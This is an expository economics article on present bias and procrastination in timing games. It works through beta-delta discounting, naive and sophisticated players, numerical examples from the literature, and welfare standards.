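# Present bias and procrastination in races: when time-inconsistent players act

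## Timing games and players who change their minds

In a timing game, the players decide only when to act. In each period, such as a day or a week, a player either acts or waits. Acting is final, and a player who waits faces the same choice in the next period. Many everyday tasks have this structure. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, give the examples of filing taxes, finishing a referee report and completing a task at work. A race is a timing game in which a player who finishes after a rival loses some or all of the reward. Two employees who want the same promotion are in a race, and so are two laboratories working toward the same patent.

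Economists usually assume that a player who decides on Monday to act on Thursday will still want to act on Thursday, unless some news arrives in between. But a player with present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, may make a sensible plan and then drop it on the day, although nothing about the task has changed. With a costly task, the player incurs a cost c in the period of acting and receives a reward v one period later. With a tempting task, the pleasure comes immediately and the cost follows.

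### Seven hours or eight

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, introduce present bias with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They write that virtually everyone asked on February 1 would prefer the seven hours, but that on April 1 most would put the work off, even though this means an extra hour. The example appeals to the reader's own experience and is not an experiment, but it isolates the change in preference that needs explaining.

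The standard formula for such preferences is

U = u(now) + β × [δ·u(one period ahead) + δ²·u(two periods ahead) + δ³·u(three periods ahead) + …]

Here u is the utility (roughly, pleasure minus pain) that the player experiences in a given period. The long-run discount factor δ represents ordinary impatience, which shrinks the weight of an event by the same proportion for each further period of waiting. The factor β represents present bias and multiplies the weight of every future period equally, however distant. A player with β = 1 has no present bias and is time-consistent. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the weights on this period and the next three are 1, 0.63, 0.567 and 0.510. The weight falls by 37 percent from this period to the next, but by only 10 percent with each later period.

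The reversal occurs with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 if one period is a fortnight and each hour of work reduces utility by one unit. February 1 is about four fortnights before April 1, so on that date the seven hours weigh 0.7 × 0.9⁴ × 7, or about 3.21, and the eight hours weigh 0.7 × 0.9⁵ × 8, or about 3.31. The player prefers the seven hours. On April 1 the seven hours are immediate and weigh 7, while the eight hours weigh 0.63 × 8 = 5.04, so the player waits. A time-consistent player with the same δ compares 7 with 7.2 on April 1 and does the work then. Any β below about 0.97 gives the same reversal here, so even a small bias is enough.

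Impatience alone cannot cause this change of mind. A time-consistent player with δ = 0.8 would choose April 15, but would choose it on February 1 as well. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) imagined a person spreading a fixed stock of consumption over time and asked when that person, free to reconsider, would stick to the original plan. The plan can change because the person discounts an event by its distance from the present, and that distance shrinks as time passes. Only discounting at a constant rate keeps the relative weight of any two dates the same whenever the person looks at them, which is what sticking to the plan requires. In the example above, April 15 weighs 0.9 times as much as April 1 when the player looks from February, but 0.63 times as much when April 1 arrives.

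O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) argue in *Present Bias* that a high but constant rate of impatience cannot explain the delays people actually show. Someone who cares 1 percent more about today than tomorrow, and who discounts at a constant rate, puts a weight of 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, on a day one year from now. That person would care roughly forty times as much about today as about the same day next year, which nobody does. Noticeable impatience from one day to the next must therefore come from something that does not compound, such as β.

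The formula is older than its use for procrastination. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, devised it for generations that each favour themselves over all their descendants. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to a single consumer in conflict with their future selves and named it "quasi-hyperbolic", because it imitates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and later of people. Those curves fall steeply at first and then flatten, while the β-δ version puts all the extra steepness into the first step. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that economists adopted it largely because it is easy to work with, but they have come to think it also describes the psychology better, since nearly all the inconsistency seems to concern the present moment. They concede that little direct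 evidence compares the two forms.

According to the same survey, discounting applies to utility when the player feels it, not to money when it changes hands. So in what follows, c stands for something like an unpleasant afternoon, and v for the benefit when the player enjoys it, which may not be the day the money arrives.

### One player, many selves

On February 1 the player has a preference about the April 1 decision but can't make that decision until April 1. Modellers therefore treat the player at each date as a separate "self" who controls only that date's choice. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and he compared the problem to a family estate that passes from brother to brother. Laibson, following work from the 1960s and 1970s, later set this up formally by treating a consumption problem lasting T periods as a game with T players. The selves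 are a way to keep track of who can choose what and when, and using them doesn't require believing that a person is literally many people.

According to Strotz, a present self who doesn't trust later selves to follow its plan has two strategies. It can precommit by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz did this by having his annual salary paid in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up the interest. Or it can plan consistently by choosing the best plan among those that later selves will actually carry out. The basic timing game does not allow precommitment. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 model, today's self can act or wait, and if it waits, it cannot control when the task gets done.

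Today's self then acts on what it expects later selves to do. The literature uses three kinds of player, who all have the same β below 1 and differ only in their forecasts of what their later selves will do.

- A **naif** believes that all future selves will be free of the bias.
- A **sophisticate** correctly predicts the bias of all future selves.
- A **partial naif** expects a future bias β̂ that lies between the true β and 1.

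In the April example, a naif is sure in February that they will work on April 1, while a sophisticate knows they will put it off. Both end up working eight hours on April 15. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that foresight makes no difference when the choice is between now and one fixed later date. It begins to matter when there are several later dates and waiting today leaves the choice among them to the person's future self.

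Strotz distinguished people who recognise their inconsistency from those who do not, but he formally analysed only the first group. George Akerlof took the second group, the naive, seriously. While living in India, he had to post a box of clothes to his friend Joseph Stiglitz. He expected the job to take a full working day and put it off for more than eight months, according to a Washington Post story carried in Rediff's *The Nobel Prize and the India connection* (2013). In *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), Akerlof explains that people delay because costs due today are "salient" and seem larger than they should, and because they do not foresee that tomorrow's costs will seem just as large tomorrow. Akerlof did not use the language of present bias, but Laibson identifies his model as the β-δ formula with δ = 1 and a consumer who lacks foresight.

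O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) later introduced the partial naif, a player who knows about their own present bias but underestimates it, in *Choice and Procrastination*. Suppose the true β is 0.7 and the player believes β̂ = 0.85. The player then expects tomorrow's self to put a weight of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 on the day after, when the true weight will be 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The model makes the strong simplifying assumptions that the player is certain of β̂, does not learn the true β from repeated disappointment, and expects future selves to hold the same mistaken forecast. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that replacing certainty with a spread of beliefs would change much, but they acknowledge that the lack of full learning is central to their analysis.

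O'Donoghue and Rabin see elements of both sophistication and naivete in most people. Some people pay for Christmas clubs and alcohol clinics, which makes sense only for someone who expects to be tempted. Others repeatedly predict that they will quit smoking tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin study the fully sophisticated and fully naive extremes to learn which predictions of the model come from present bias and which come from people's forecasts of their own behavior. In their later survey, they caution that an apparent commitment can itself result from a bad forecast. Someone who keeps buying small packets of snacks may be trying to limit how much they eat later, or may simply believe each time that one small packet will be enough.

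### What each self does, given what it expects

Today's self evaluates a task with cost 5 and reward 10, still with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9.

| What happens | Value to today's self |
|---|---|
| Today's self acts | −5 + 0.63 × 10 = 1.30 |
| Tomorrow's self acts | 0.63 × (−5) + 0.567 × 10 = 2.52 |
| No self ever acts | 0 |

Today's self would most like tomorrow's self to do the task, but would rather do it today than never have it done. The choice therefore depends on what today's self believes tomorrow's self will do. A naif predicts this by setting β to 1. With that value, acting tomorrow is worth −5 + 9 = 4 to tomorrow's self and waiting another day is worth 3.6, so the naif confidently expects the task to get done tomorrow. A sophisticate knows that tomorrow's self will face the same payoffs shown in the table.

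A perception-perfect strategy is a plan in which each self does what is best for it now, given what it believes later selves will do. The plan covers every date, including dates after the task is finished, because earlier selves need to predict what later selves would do if the task were still undone. The naif acts now if, by today's preferences, acting now beats acting at every later date, since it expects later selves to carry out the plan it prefers today. The sophisticate compares acting now only with acting at the next date when a later self would act. For the partial naif, Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, sets out a calculation in two steps. The first step finds what a sophisticate with bias β̂ would do at each date, and the second finds what each self would choose under its true β, given that forecast.

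An online textbook chapter, *Sophisticated present bias*, explains that naifs reason forward from today and start again each period, while sophisticates reason backward from the last date. In the April example, a sophisticate starts with April 15, when there is no choice left, then considers April 1 and sees that their self on that date will wait. They therefore conclude on February 1 that the seven-hour plan was never available.

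Game theorists call the result of this backward reasoning a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies from any point in the game onward, even points that play never reaches. This rules out empty promises, such as a plan to act tomorrow that tomorrow's self would have no reason to carry out. Sarver notes that a sophisticate's perception-perfect strategy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium among the selves. A naif's strategy is not, because it rests on a false belief about what the other selves will do.

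A player may use a mixed strategy, doing the task in a given period with some probability λ, called the completion probability. A self leaves its choice to chance only if acting and waiting are worth the same to it. In the table, waiting is worth 2.52 if tomorrow's self is sure to act and nothing if no later self ever will. At some probability of later action between these extremes, waiting is worth 1.30, the same as acting now, and today's self is indifferent. O'Donoghue and Rabin avoid such cases in their 1999 model by assuming that an indifferent player acts.

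Judging that a player waits too long requires a standard. The usual one is the long-run view, the judgement of a player who looks at all dates in advance and puts no extra weight on any of them. Procrastination means waiting when a time-consistent player with the same δ would act. Acting when that player would wait is acting too soon, which O'Donoghue and Rabin call preproperation. The choice of standard is disputable because it favours some of a person's sincere preferences over others. Strotz thought that respecting the consumer's own wishes lost its meaning here, although he was willing to trust people's decisions about dates that were not close. Another approach counts one outcome as better only if the person's selves at every date agree that it is. O'Donoghue and Rabin defend the long-run view partly because the two approaches often lead to the same conclusion.

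### Adding a rival

So far, the player's only opponents have been their own later selves. In *On Rush and Procrastination*, Brocas and Carrillo (1999) model two such players competing for an activity that can benefit at most one of them. In the table, waiting was worth 2.52 to today's self if tomorrow's self acts. With a rival, waiting is worth that much only if the rival also waits today. If the rival finishes first, there is nothing left for tomorrow's self to win, even if it is willing to work.

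When two present-biased players race, each must predict what both their own future selves and their rival's will do. The rival is also a sequence of selves, each tempted to leave the job to the next and each watching the first player for signs of delay. Present-biased players can also affect each other's timing without being rivals. *Doing It When Others Do* (Cerrone, 2020) studies people who find a chore less unpleasant in company, so that choosing when to act becomes a game between them. In a race, present bias and rivalry can push a player in opposite directions, because the bias encourages delay by making today's effort look large, while the rival encourages acting sooner by making tomorrow's reward less certain.

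The definitions of naif and sophisticate specify what players believe about their own future behavior, but not what they believe about their rival's. A naif might expect the rival to be as dependable as they expect to be themselves, or might see in the rival the self-control problem they don't notice in themselves.

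## One person, one task and a deadline

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin model a single player, without rivals, who must do a task exactly once within T periods and cannot precommit to a date. A player who has not acted before period T must act then. Acting in period t costs c(t) and earns v(t). Both amounts can change from period to period, and the player knows every value from the start.

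Tasks such as writing a paper or mowing the lawn have an immediate cost, while seeing a film or taking a holiday has an immediate reward. If the cost and reward both came later, β would shrink them equally, so present bias would make no difference.

The model sets δ = 1. This loses nothing, because a modeller can build ordinary discounting into the amounts themselves. With δ = 0.9, a cost of 5 in period 2 simply goes in as 0.9² × 5 = 4.05. For the self in period t, then:

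- acting now is worth β·v(t) − c(t) if the cost is immediate, and v(t) − β·c(t) if the reward is immediate;
- acting in a later period s is worth β·[v(s) − c(s)] either way.

### Putting off a cost

A player has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The cinema is showing a mediocre film, then a good one, then a great one, and finally a Johnny Depp film, the best of all. Missing them would mean utility losses of 3, 5, 8 and 13, respectively. The report earns the same reward whenever the player writes it, so only the losses matter. With β = 1/2, the player gives a loss on any later Saturday half the weight of the same loss today.

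A time-consistent player writes the report on the first Saturday, when the cost is lowest. The other two players compare today's cost with the discounted cost they expect if they wait.

| Saturday | Cost today | Naif expects, if it waits | Sophisticate expects, if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | ½ × 5 = 2.5, so waits | ½ × 5 = 2.5, so waits |
| 2 | 5 | ½ × 8 = 4, so waits | ½ × 13 = 6.5, so acts |
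| 3 | 8 | ½ × 13 = 6.5, so waits | ½ × 13 = 6.5, so would wait |
| 4 | 13 | has to act | would have to act |

The naif puts off the report three times, each time sure of writing it the following week, and so misses the Johnny Depp film. We work out the sophisticate's column from the bottom up. The third self would leave the report to the fourth. The second self knows this, and would rather give up the good film than the best one. So the first self can go to the cinema, because the second will write the report.

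O'Donoghue and Rabin see some merit in the idea that the naif would learn after a few such Saturdays, but they point out that people who know they are usually too optimistic about finishing projects are still too optimistic about the current one.

Sarver notes that when the reward is constant, a naif puts the task off whenever next period's cost is less than 1/β times today's. The naif will therefore wait even if the cost almost doubles when β = 1/2, but only if it grows by less than about 43 percent when β = 0.7. In the cinema example the cost grows by at least 60 percent each week, so with β = 0.7 all three players would write the report on the first Saturday. If the costs were instead 3, 4, 5.5 and 7.5, still with β = 0.7, the sophisticate would again act in period 2 and the naif in period 4.

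Sarver also extends the example to any number of periods, with β = 1/2 and a cost that grows by half each period. The naif always waits until the deadline. The sophisticate acts in period 1 if the number of periods is odd and in period 2 if it is even, because the selves, counted back from the deadline, alternate between acting and waiting. It's hard to believe that anyone's behavior today depends on whether a distant deadline is an odd or an even number of weeks away. Sarver attributes this partly to backward reasoning, which leads to implausible results in other games too, and partly to the fixed horizon and the lack of uncertainty. A task with no deadline has no last self to reason back from, so it needs a different solution.

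### Taking a reward too soon

Now the player has a coupon for one film, and the same four films are showing. The numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 are immediate rewards, and there are no costs. A time-consistent player waits for the Johnny Depp film.

The naif also plans to wait for the film worth 13. Before its Saturday arrives, the naif values that film at ½ × 13 = 6.5, which is more than the 3 on offer on the first Saturday and the 5 on the second. On the third Saturday, the great film is worth 8 immediately, which is more than 6.5, so the naif uses the coupon.

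The sophisticate foresees that the third self would take 8 rather than wait for 6.5. The second self knows it will never see the Johnny Depp film, so it compares today's film with the great one, which is worth ½ × 8 = 4 to it, and would take its 5. The first self then chooses between 3 now and ½ × 5 = 2.5 later, and spends the coupon on the mediocre film. If it could bind the later selves, it would commit them to the Johnny Depp film, and it would prefer even the great film to the mediocre one.

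O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this unravelling of patience to the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and each does better in any single round by not cooperating. Both know which round is last and neither cooperates in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. In 1982 David Kreps and colleagues showed that a little uncertainty can keep cooperation going for most of a long game. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that uncertainty would also preserve some of the sophisticate's patience, but they have two doubts. First, even in the repeated game, cooperation is unlikely during a long stretch at the end. Second, cooperation lasts in that game because each player's conduct signals what that player will do later, whereas each self moves only once. Today's self would have to take yesterday's restraint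 as a sign that tomorrow's self will also hold out, which makes sense only if today's self doesn't know its own β.

### What holds for any schedule

According to Proposition 1 of the paper, a naif never acts before a time-consistent player when costs are immediate, and never acts after one when rewards are. A naif expects to behave like a time-consistent player from tomorrow on, so the two differ only in the weight they put on today. With immediate costs, the naif acts in period t only if, for every later period s,

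β·v(t) − c(t) ≥ β·[v(s) − c(s)], or equivalently v(t) − c(t)/β ≥ v(s) − c(s).

Dividing by β makes today's cost look bigger. If acting now is better than waiting even at that inflated cost, it is also better at the true cost, so a time-consistent player would act too. With immediate rewards, the same division makes today's reward look bigger, so the naif acts whenever a time-consistent player would.

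Under Proposition 2, a sophisticate never acts later than a naif with the same β, whether the cost or the reward is immediate. A naif acts only if acting now looks better than acting at any later date, while a sophisticate acts if it looks better than waiting until the next date at which a later self would really act. So in any period when the naif would act, the sophisticate would too. The sophisticate expects worse behavior from later selves and therefore sees less to gain from waiting.

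Together the propositions imply that a sophisticate facing immediate rewards never acts later than a time-consistent player. With immediate costs, they don't determine which of the two acts earlier. Suppose a player must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. Writing it means missing basketball on television on Friday, college football on Saturday or professional football on Sunday, at a cost of 3, 8 or 13 respectively. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday night and 18 if written on either full day, and β is again 1/2.

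The time-consistent player compares 9 for Friday, 10 for Saturday and 5 for Sunday, and writes on Saturday. On Friday, the naif plans to do the same, because writing immediately is worth ½ × 12 − 3 = 3 and waiting until Saturday is worth ½ × 10 = 5. But on Saturday, writing is worth ½ × 18 − 8 = 1 and waiting until Sunday is worth ½ × 5 = 2.5, so the naif writes on Sunday. The sophisticate knows on Friday that he would also put off writing on Saturday. He therefore chooses between 3 for writing on Friday and 2.5 for writing on Sunday, and writes on Friday, before the time-consistent player. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this "preemptive overcontrol". An observer would see a person with a bias toward delay working early, which is one reason they warn economists against assuming sophistication and then attributing every result to present bias.

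Proposition 2 compares only full sophistication with full naivete. Sarver uses the report example, with its costs of 3, 5, 8 and 13, to consider partial naifs. Suppose a partial naif believes β̂ = 0.62 when the true β is 0.5. This player predicts that the third self would write the report, because 8 is just below 0.62 × 13 = 8.06, and that the second self would leave it to the third, because 0.62 × 8 = 4.96 is just below 5. The player therefore expects waiting to lead to a cost of 8 on the third Saturday. That cost counts as 4 today, more than the cost of 3 for writing the report now, so the player writes it at once. The partial naif finishes before the sophisticate, who waits until the second Saturday, because the partial naif slightly overestimates a later self's resolve.

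The order can also reverse when the player must do the task more than once. O'Donoghue and Rabin take three periods with immediate rewards of 6, 11 and 21 and at most one completion per period. With β = 1/2 and a single task, the sophisticate acts in period 1, the naif in period 2 and the time-consistent player in period 3. If the player must do it twice, the naif acts in periods 1 and 2, but the sophisticate acts in periods 2 and 3, like the time-consistent player. Waiting in period 1 commits the sophisticate to this schedule, because it leaves two tasks for the two remaining periods and the period-2 self cannot finish early.

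### Choices no time-consistent player makes

Economists looking for proof of time inconsistency had mostly studied commitment devices such as Christmas clubs, which can reveal only sophisticates. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when someone does a task can be enough to reveal either type. They identify two rules that time-consistent players never break, even if their discount rate varies from period to period.

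One rule, dominance, is that a player never does the task at a cost and for no reward if another date offers a reward at no cost. A sophisticate with β = 1/2 violates it when the immediate rewards in periods 1 to 3 are 0, 5 and 1 and the delayed costs are 1, 8 and 0. Doing the task in period 3 would bring a reward of 1 at no cost. But the period-2 self would take the reward of 5 and leave the cost of 8 for later, a net loss of 3. To prevent that, the period-1 self does the task immediately, at a cost of 1 and for no reward.

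A naif with the same β breaks the rule when costs are immediate, the rewards in periods 1 to 3 are 1, 8 and 0, and the costs are 0, 5 and 1. The naif could get a reward of 1 at no cost in period 1, but waits for the net gain of 3 in period 2. In period 2, the immediate cost of 5 looks too big, so the naif does the task in period 3, at a cost of 1 and for no reward.

The other rule is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing an option the player doesn't choose should not change the choice. Both types break it with the weekend paper. The sophisticate writes on Friday when Sunday is available. If Sunday is removed, Saturday's self can no longer put the work off, so the sophisticate waits for Saturday. The naif writes on Sunday when Saturday is available. If Saturday is removed, the naif has to choose on Friday between 3 now and 2.5 for Sunday, and writes on Friday. Proposition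 5 shows that, for every β below 1, both types break both rules on some schedule.

Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, proposes a test that distinguishes naifs from sophisticates by how they react to an added opportunity they don't use. Such an opportunity can make a naif act later but never earlier, and a sophisticate act earlier but never later. In Freeman's example, a professor moves an assignment's deadline from the start of the exam period to its end. A naive student may start later because she trusts that she will use the extra time. A student who expects to waste that time and end up writing just before an important exam may finish sooner than under the old deadline. The result does not depend on the β-δ formula. Within that formula, a partial naif can show both reactions, though on different sets of dates.

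Such tests need an observer who knows which options the player had and preferably sees the same person choose from two different sets. A single record of completion dates reveals much less if the inconvenience of the task varies at random and only the player can see it. Heidhues and Strack construct a sophisticate with β = 0.8 and a time-consistent player who each have thirty days to pay a parking fine, with the inconvenience of paying drawn from slightly different distributions. Their chances of paying on any given day, if they haven't yet paid, differ by less than half a percentage point. A player of either type who reaches the last day without paying has about a 73 percent chance of paying then, so a last-minute payment does not prove present bias. The time-consistent player delays only because a more convenient day might still come.

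### How much a small bias can hurt

O'Donoghue and Rabin measure harm by long-run utility, which is v(t) − c(t) for doing the task in period t. The loss is a time-consistent player's long-run utility minus the biased player's. If stakes are unlimited, a single bad decision can cause a loss of any size, however small the bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore cap every reward and every cost at X. The loss then can't exceed 2X, the difference between a reward of X at no cost and a cost of X with no reward.

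When β is at least 1/2, the worst losses under this cap are as follows.

| | Sophisticate | Naif |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cost | X·(1 − β)/β | 2X |
| Immediate reward | 2X | X·(1 − β)/β |

As β approaches 1, the smaller losses fall toward zero, while the losses of 2X do not change. At β = 0.9 and X = 100, the losses in the table are 11.1 and 200.

A schedule built on the pattern of their proof shows how a naif can lose almost 200. For fifty days the reward stays at 100 while the immediate cost rises 10 percent a day, from 1 to a cap of 100. After that the cost stays at 100 and the reward falls by 11 a day, reaching zero on day 60. While the cost is rising, the naif weighs tomorrow's cost at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of today's, so waiting one more day always looks slightly better. Once the reward starts falling, putting off the cost of 100 by a day seems to save 10, while the naif weighs the lost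 reward at only 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. The naif therefore waits until day 60 and bears a cost of 100 for no reward. Doing the task on day 1 would have brought a reward of 100 at a cost of 1, so the loss is 199. If the task were optional, the naif would never do it and would lose 99.

A sophisticate acts on day 1 or day 2 of the same schedule. The sophisticate knows which later self will act, and so makes one decision to delay rather than fifty-nine. In period t the sophisticate waits for period s only if β·v(t) − c(t) is less than β·[v(s) − c(s)], so the long-run loss from waiting is below c(t)·(1 − β)/β. The proof must also cover a sophisticate who acts before the time-consistent player. When costs are immediate, a self that acts does so even though present bias exaggerates the cost, so acting then must be at least as good in the long run as leaving the task to the next self who would act.

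Swapping the two sets of numbers reverses the result. The climbing amount becomes an immediate reward and the other a delayed cost. Day 60 now offers 100 at no cost, and a time-consistent player waits for it. The self on day 59 would rather take 100 at once, at a later cost of 1. The self on day 58, knowing this, would take 100 at a later cost of 12. The same reasoning repeats back to day 1, when the sophisticate takes a reward of 1 at a later cost of 100, again losing 199. The naif keeps expecting to wait until day 60, gives in on day 59 and loses 1.

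With immediate costs, a sophisticate always does at least as well as a naif in the long run, but with immediate rewards either can do better. In the task with rewards of 0, 5 and 1 and costs of 1, 8 and 0, a time-consistent player acts in period 3 and gets 1. A sophisticate acts in period 1 and gets −1, which is 2 less. A naif plans to wait for period 3 but gives in to the reward of 5 in period 2 and gets −3, which is 4 less than the time-consistent player. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this a "temptation trap".

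Sarver finds that any amount of naivete can be enough to do serious damage. With β = 0.7 and β̂ = 0.75, a cost that grows by 40 percent each period makes every self wait, since 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 is below 1, and makes every self expect the next one to act, since 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05 is above 1. For any fixed schedule, a partial naif whose β̂ is close enough to β behaves exactly like a sophisticate. But however close β̂ is, some other schedule will cause that player a very large loss.

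### Whose preferences count

All these losses depend on the long-run view, and critics ask why a person's other selves should accept it. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) collects several of these objections. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer object to a planner who forever guards the interests of "nonexistent former selves". Ariel Rubinstein asks why the first self's utility should be the basis for judging welfare, and Isabelle Brocas, Juan Carrillo and Mathias Dewatripont find "no normative foundation" for the practice.

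The Pareto criterion avoids favoring any one self by requiring the selves at every date to agree. O'Donoghue and Rabin find this too demanding. In the coupon example, the naif sees the great film on the third Saturday instead of the Johnny Depp film on the fourth. The selves on Saturdays 1, 2 and 4 would all have preferred the Johnny Depp film, but the self on Saturday 3 would not, so the criterion leaves the two films unranked. O'Donoghue and Rabin think a criterion for self-control problems shouldn't give a veto to the self who is giving in to temptation. Akerlof likewise treats the long-run preferences as the person's true ones.

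They also reply that their main results don't need the long-run view. With immediate costs, a sophisticate always chooses a Pareto-optimal strategy, meaning that no alternative is better by the Pareto criterion, while a naif may not. The reverse is true with immediate rewards. In the report example, all four selves would rather the player had written it on the first Saturday than on the fourth, so the naif's delay is a mistake by either standard. But the first self prefers the sophisticate's one-week delay, and only the long-run view counts it as a loss. The reply therefore works for the severe losses, which matter most to the argument, but doesn't settle the milder cases.

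Caliendo and Findley give the long-run view more support when the same temptation recurs. In their example, a tree bears one fruit per period, worth 1 if eaten immediately and 2 if left to ripen for a period. With β = 0.4, a sophisticate always eats it unripe. With two decision dates, the first self would lose by following the long-run plan, because a ripe fruit next period is worth only 0.8 to it. With three dates, the plan gives that self two ripe fruits later, worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, against 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 from eating unripe fruit now and next period. The later selves also gain, so every self prefers the long-run plan. Agreement is easier with more selves because each gives something up only once, for its own patience, and benefits from the patience of all the others. Caliendo and Findley don't extend the result to naifs, whose welfare is harder to define because the future they expect differs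 from the one they get.

The choice of standard has practical consequences. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that a person may grow fat on potato chips because of poor self-control or because the pleasure is worth it to them, and only in the first case is the person buying too many chips. In their later survey, they acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a criterion, but predict that long-run utility will eventually be accepted as the best single one. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, prefer to rely on choices alone. Roughly, they rank one option above another if people never choose the other when the first is available, so their standard never overrules a choice.

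Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, criticize both older standards because the Pareto criterion leaves some outcomes unranked and long-run utility can conflict with the Pareto principle. They propose rescaling each self's utility so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, then adding the scores. If the four selves in the report example ignore past costs, the totals for writing the report on Saturdays 1 to 4 are about 3.88, 3.23, 2.01 and 0.19. The method therefore ranks the Saturdays in the same order as the long-run view, and the sophisticate's week of delay is a loss by this measure even though the first self prefers it.

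## How cost, reward and discounting set the length of the delay

Without a deadline, each self can leave the task to a later one. Brocas and Carrillo analyse the simplest version of this problem before they add a rival. The cost c and the reward v never change, so no date is better than any other, and a time-consistent player either acts at once or never acts. If a player delays the task and then does it, the delay comes from present bias.

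### When each self would rather leave it to the next

Acting now is worth βδv − c to today's self, and never acting is worth 0. Today's self therefore prefers acting now to never acting if

c < βδv.

If tomorrow's self acts instead, the cost and the reward both move one period further away, and today's self values the result at βδ(δv − c). It prefers this to acting now if βδv − c < βδ(δv − c). Collecting the terms in c gives

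c > L(β) = (1 − δ)βδv / (1 − βδ).

With β = 0.7, δ = 0.9 and v = 10, the upper limit βδv is 6.3 and the lower limit L(β) is 1.70. When the cost is between these limits, each self wants the task done but would prefer the next self to do it. For example, if the cost is 4, waiting one period reduces the discounted cost by 1.48, from 4 to 2.52, but reduces the discounted reward by only 0.63, from 6.3 to 5.67.

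A time-consistent player has β = 1, so both limits equal δv, which is 9 here. No cost makes this player want to do the task but delay it, so the player acts at once at any cost below 9.

A naif expects tomorrow's self to behave this way. At any cost below 9, the naif is sure that the task will get done tomorrow if not today, and so compares only those two days. If the cost is 1.70 or less, the naif acts at once. If it is higher, the naif waits, makes the same comparison the next day and never acts. With these numbers, a naif does the task only if the reward is at least about 5.9 times the cost.

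At a cost between 6.3 and 9, the sophisticate never acts either, because no self thinks the task worth doing now. A time-consistent player would do it, so this is procrastination in the sense used so far. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin use the word more narrowly, to mean never doing a task that the player would rather do now than never. At a cost between 1.70 and 6.3, a naif waits forever, and the sophisticate's behavior is harder to work out.

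### Acting every fourth period

A sophisticate can't assume that tomorrow's self will act, because tomorrow's self has the same reason to wait. The values below, for a cost of 4, show how long a delay today's self would accept if it could be sure that the task would get done at the end.

| When the task gets done | Value to today's self |
|---|---|
| Now | 2.300 |
| In one period | 3.150 |
| In two periods | 2.835 |
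| In three periods | 2.552 |
| In four periods | 2.296 |
| Never | 0 |

Today's self would accept a delay of up to three periods but would narrowly reject four. So the sophisticate's plan can be a fixed cycle in which every fourth self acts if the task is still undone. A self whose turn it is acts because waiting would delay the task by four periods. The other selves wait because they know a later self will act within three.

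The cycle can start in any of four places, so the player may act in period 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the player's preferences don't determine which. O'Donoghue and Rabin justify these cycles by appeal to a problem with a very distant deadline. If the player has 100 periods, the last self would act, and so would the selves in periods 96, 92 and so on back to period 4. With 101 periods, the same count leads back to period 1. Choosing where the cycle starts therefore implicitly brings back the dependence on a remote deadline that Sarver found so implausible. The longest possible wait is a more plausible prediction, because it depends only on how much delay a self will tolerate.

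### Leaving it to chance

Brocas and Carrillo look instead for an equilibrium in which every self behaves alike, since every self faces the same problem. They find exactly one, in which each self acts with some probability λ between 0 and 1 and so must be indifferent between acting and waiting. If every self were certain to act, today's self would leave the task to tomorrow's, and if no self ever acted, today's self would do it.

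If today's self waits, the task gets done in one period with probability λ, in two periods with probability (1 − λ)λ, and so on. Today's self is indifferent if

βδv − c = βδ(δv − c) × [λ + δ(1 − λ)λ + δ²(1 − λ)²λ + …].

The sum in brackets equals λ / [1 − δ(1 − λ)]. Solving for λ gives the equilibrium completion probability

λ* = [(1 − δ) / (δ(1 − β))] × (βδv/c − 1).

At a cost of 4, λ* is 0.370 × 0.575, or 0.213. The player waits 3.7 periods on average, and there is a 9 percent chance that the task is still undone after ten. Because the delay is random, two players with identical preferences and tasks can finish weeks apart. Brocas and Carrillo offer this as a reason why people finish similar unpleasant tasks after very different delays.

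In the random equilibrium, each self is indifferent between acting and waiting, so it gains nothing from acting with one probability rather than another. The probability must be just low enough that earlier selves can't count on later ones to act. Acting at random may seem odd for a person who knows their own mind, and O'Donoghue and Rabin mention this equilibrium only in a footnote, setting it aside because a long problem with a deadline almost never produces it. But the cyclical equilibrium requires the selves to agree on which dates to act, and nothing in the task determines those dates, so neither solution is obviously the natural one.

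The random equilibrium and the cycle do almost the same harm. From the long-run view, acting at once is worth 5, the random equilibrium is worth 3.651 on average, and the cycle is worth 3.645 when it starts with the longest wait. In both, the player stops waiting at about the point where today's self would lose more than it gains from further delay.

### What lengthens the wait

The next table changes one thing at a time from the case with β = 0.7, δ = 0.9, v = 10 and c = 4, except in the last row, where both the cost and the reward rise.

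| Change | λ* | Average wait, random equilibrium | Longest wait, fixed cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.213 | 3.7 | 3 |
| β = 0.8 | 0.444 | 1.3 | 2 |
| v = 12 | 0.330 | 2.0 | 2 |
| c = 5 | 0.096 | 9.4 | 7 |
| δ = 0.95 | 0.116 | 7.6 | 7 |
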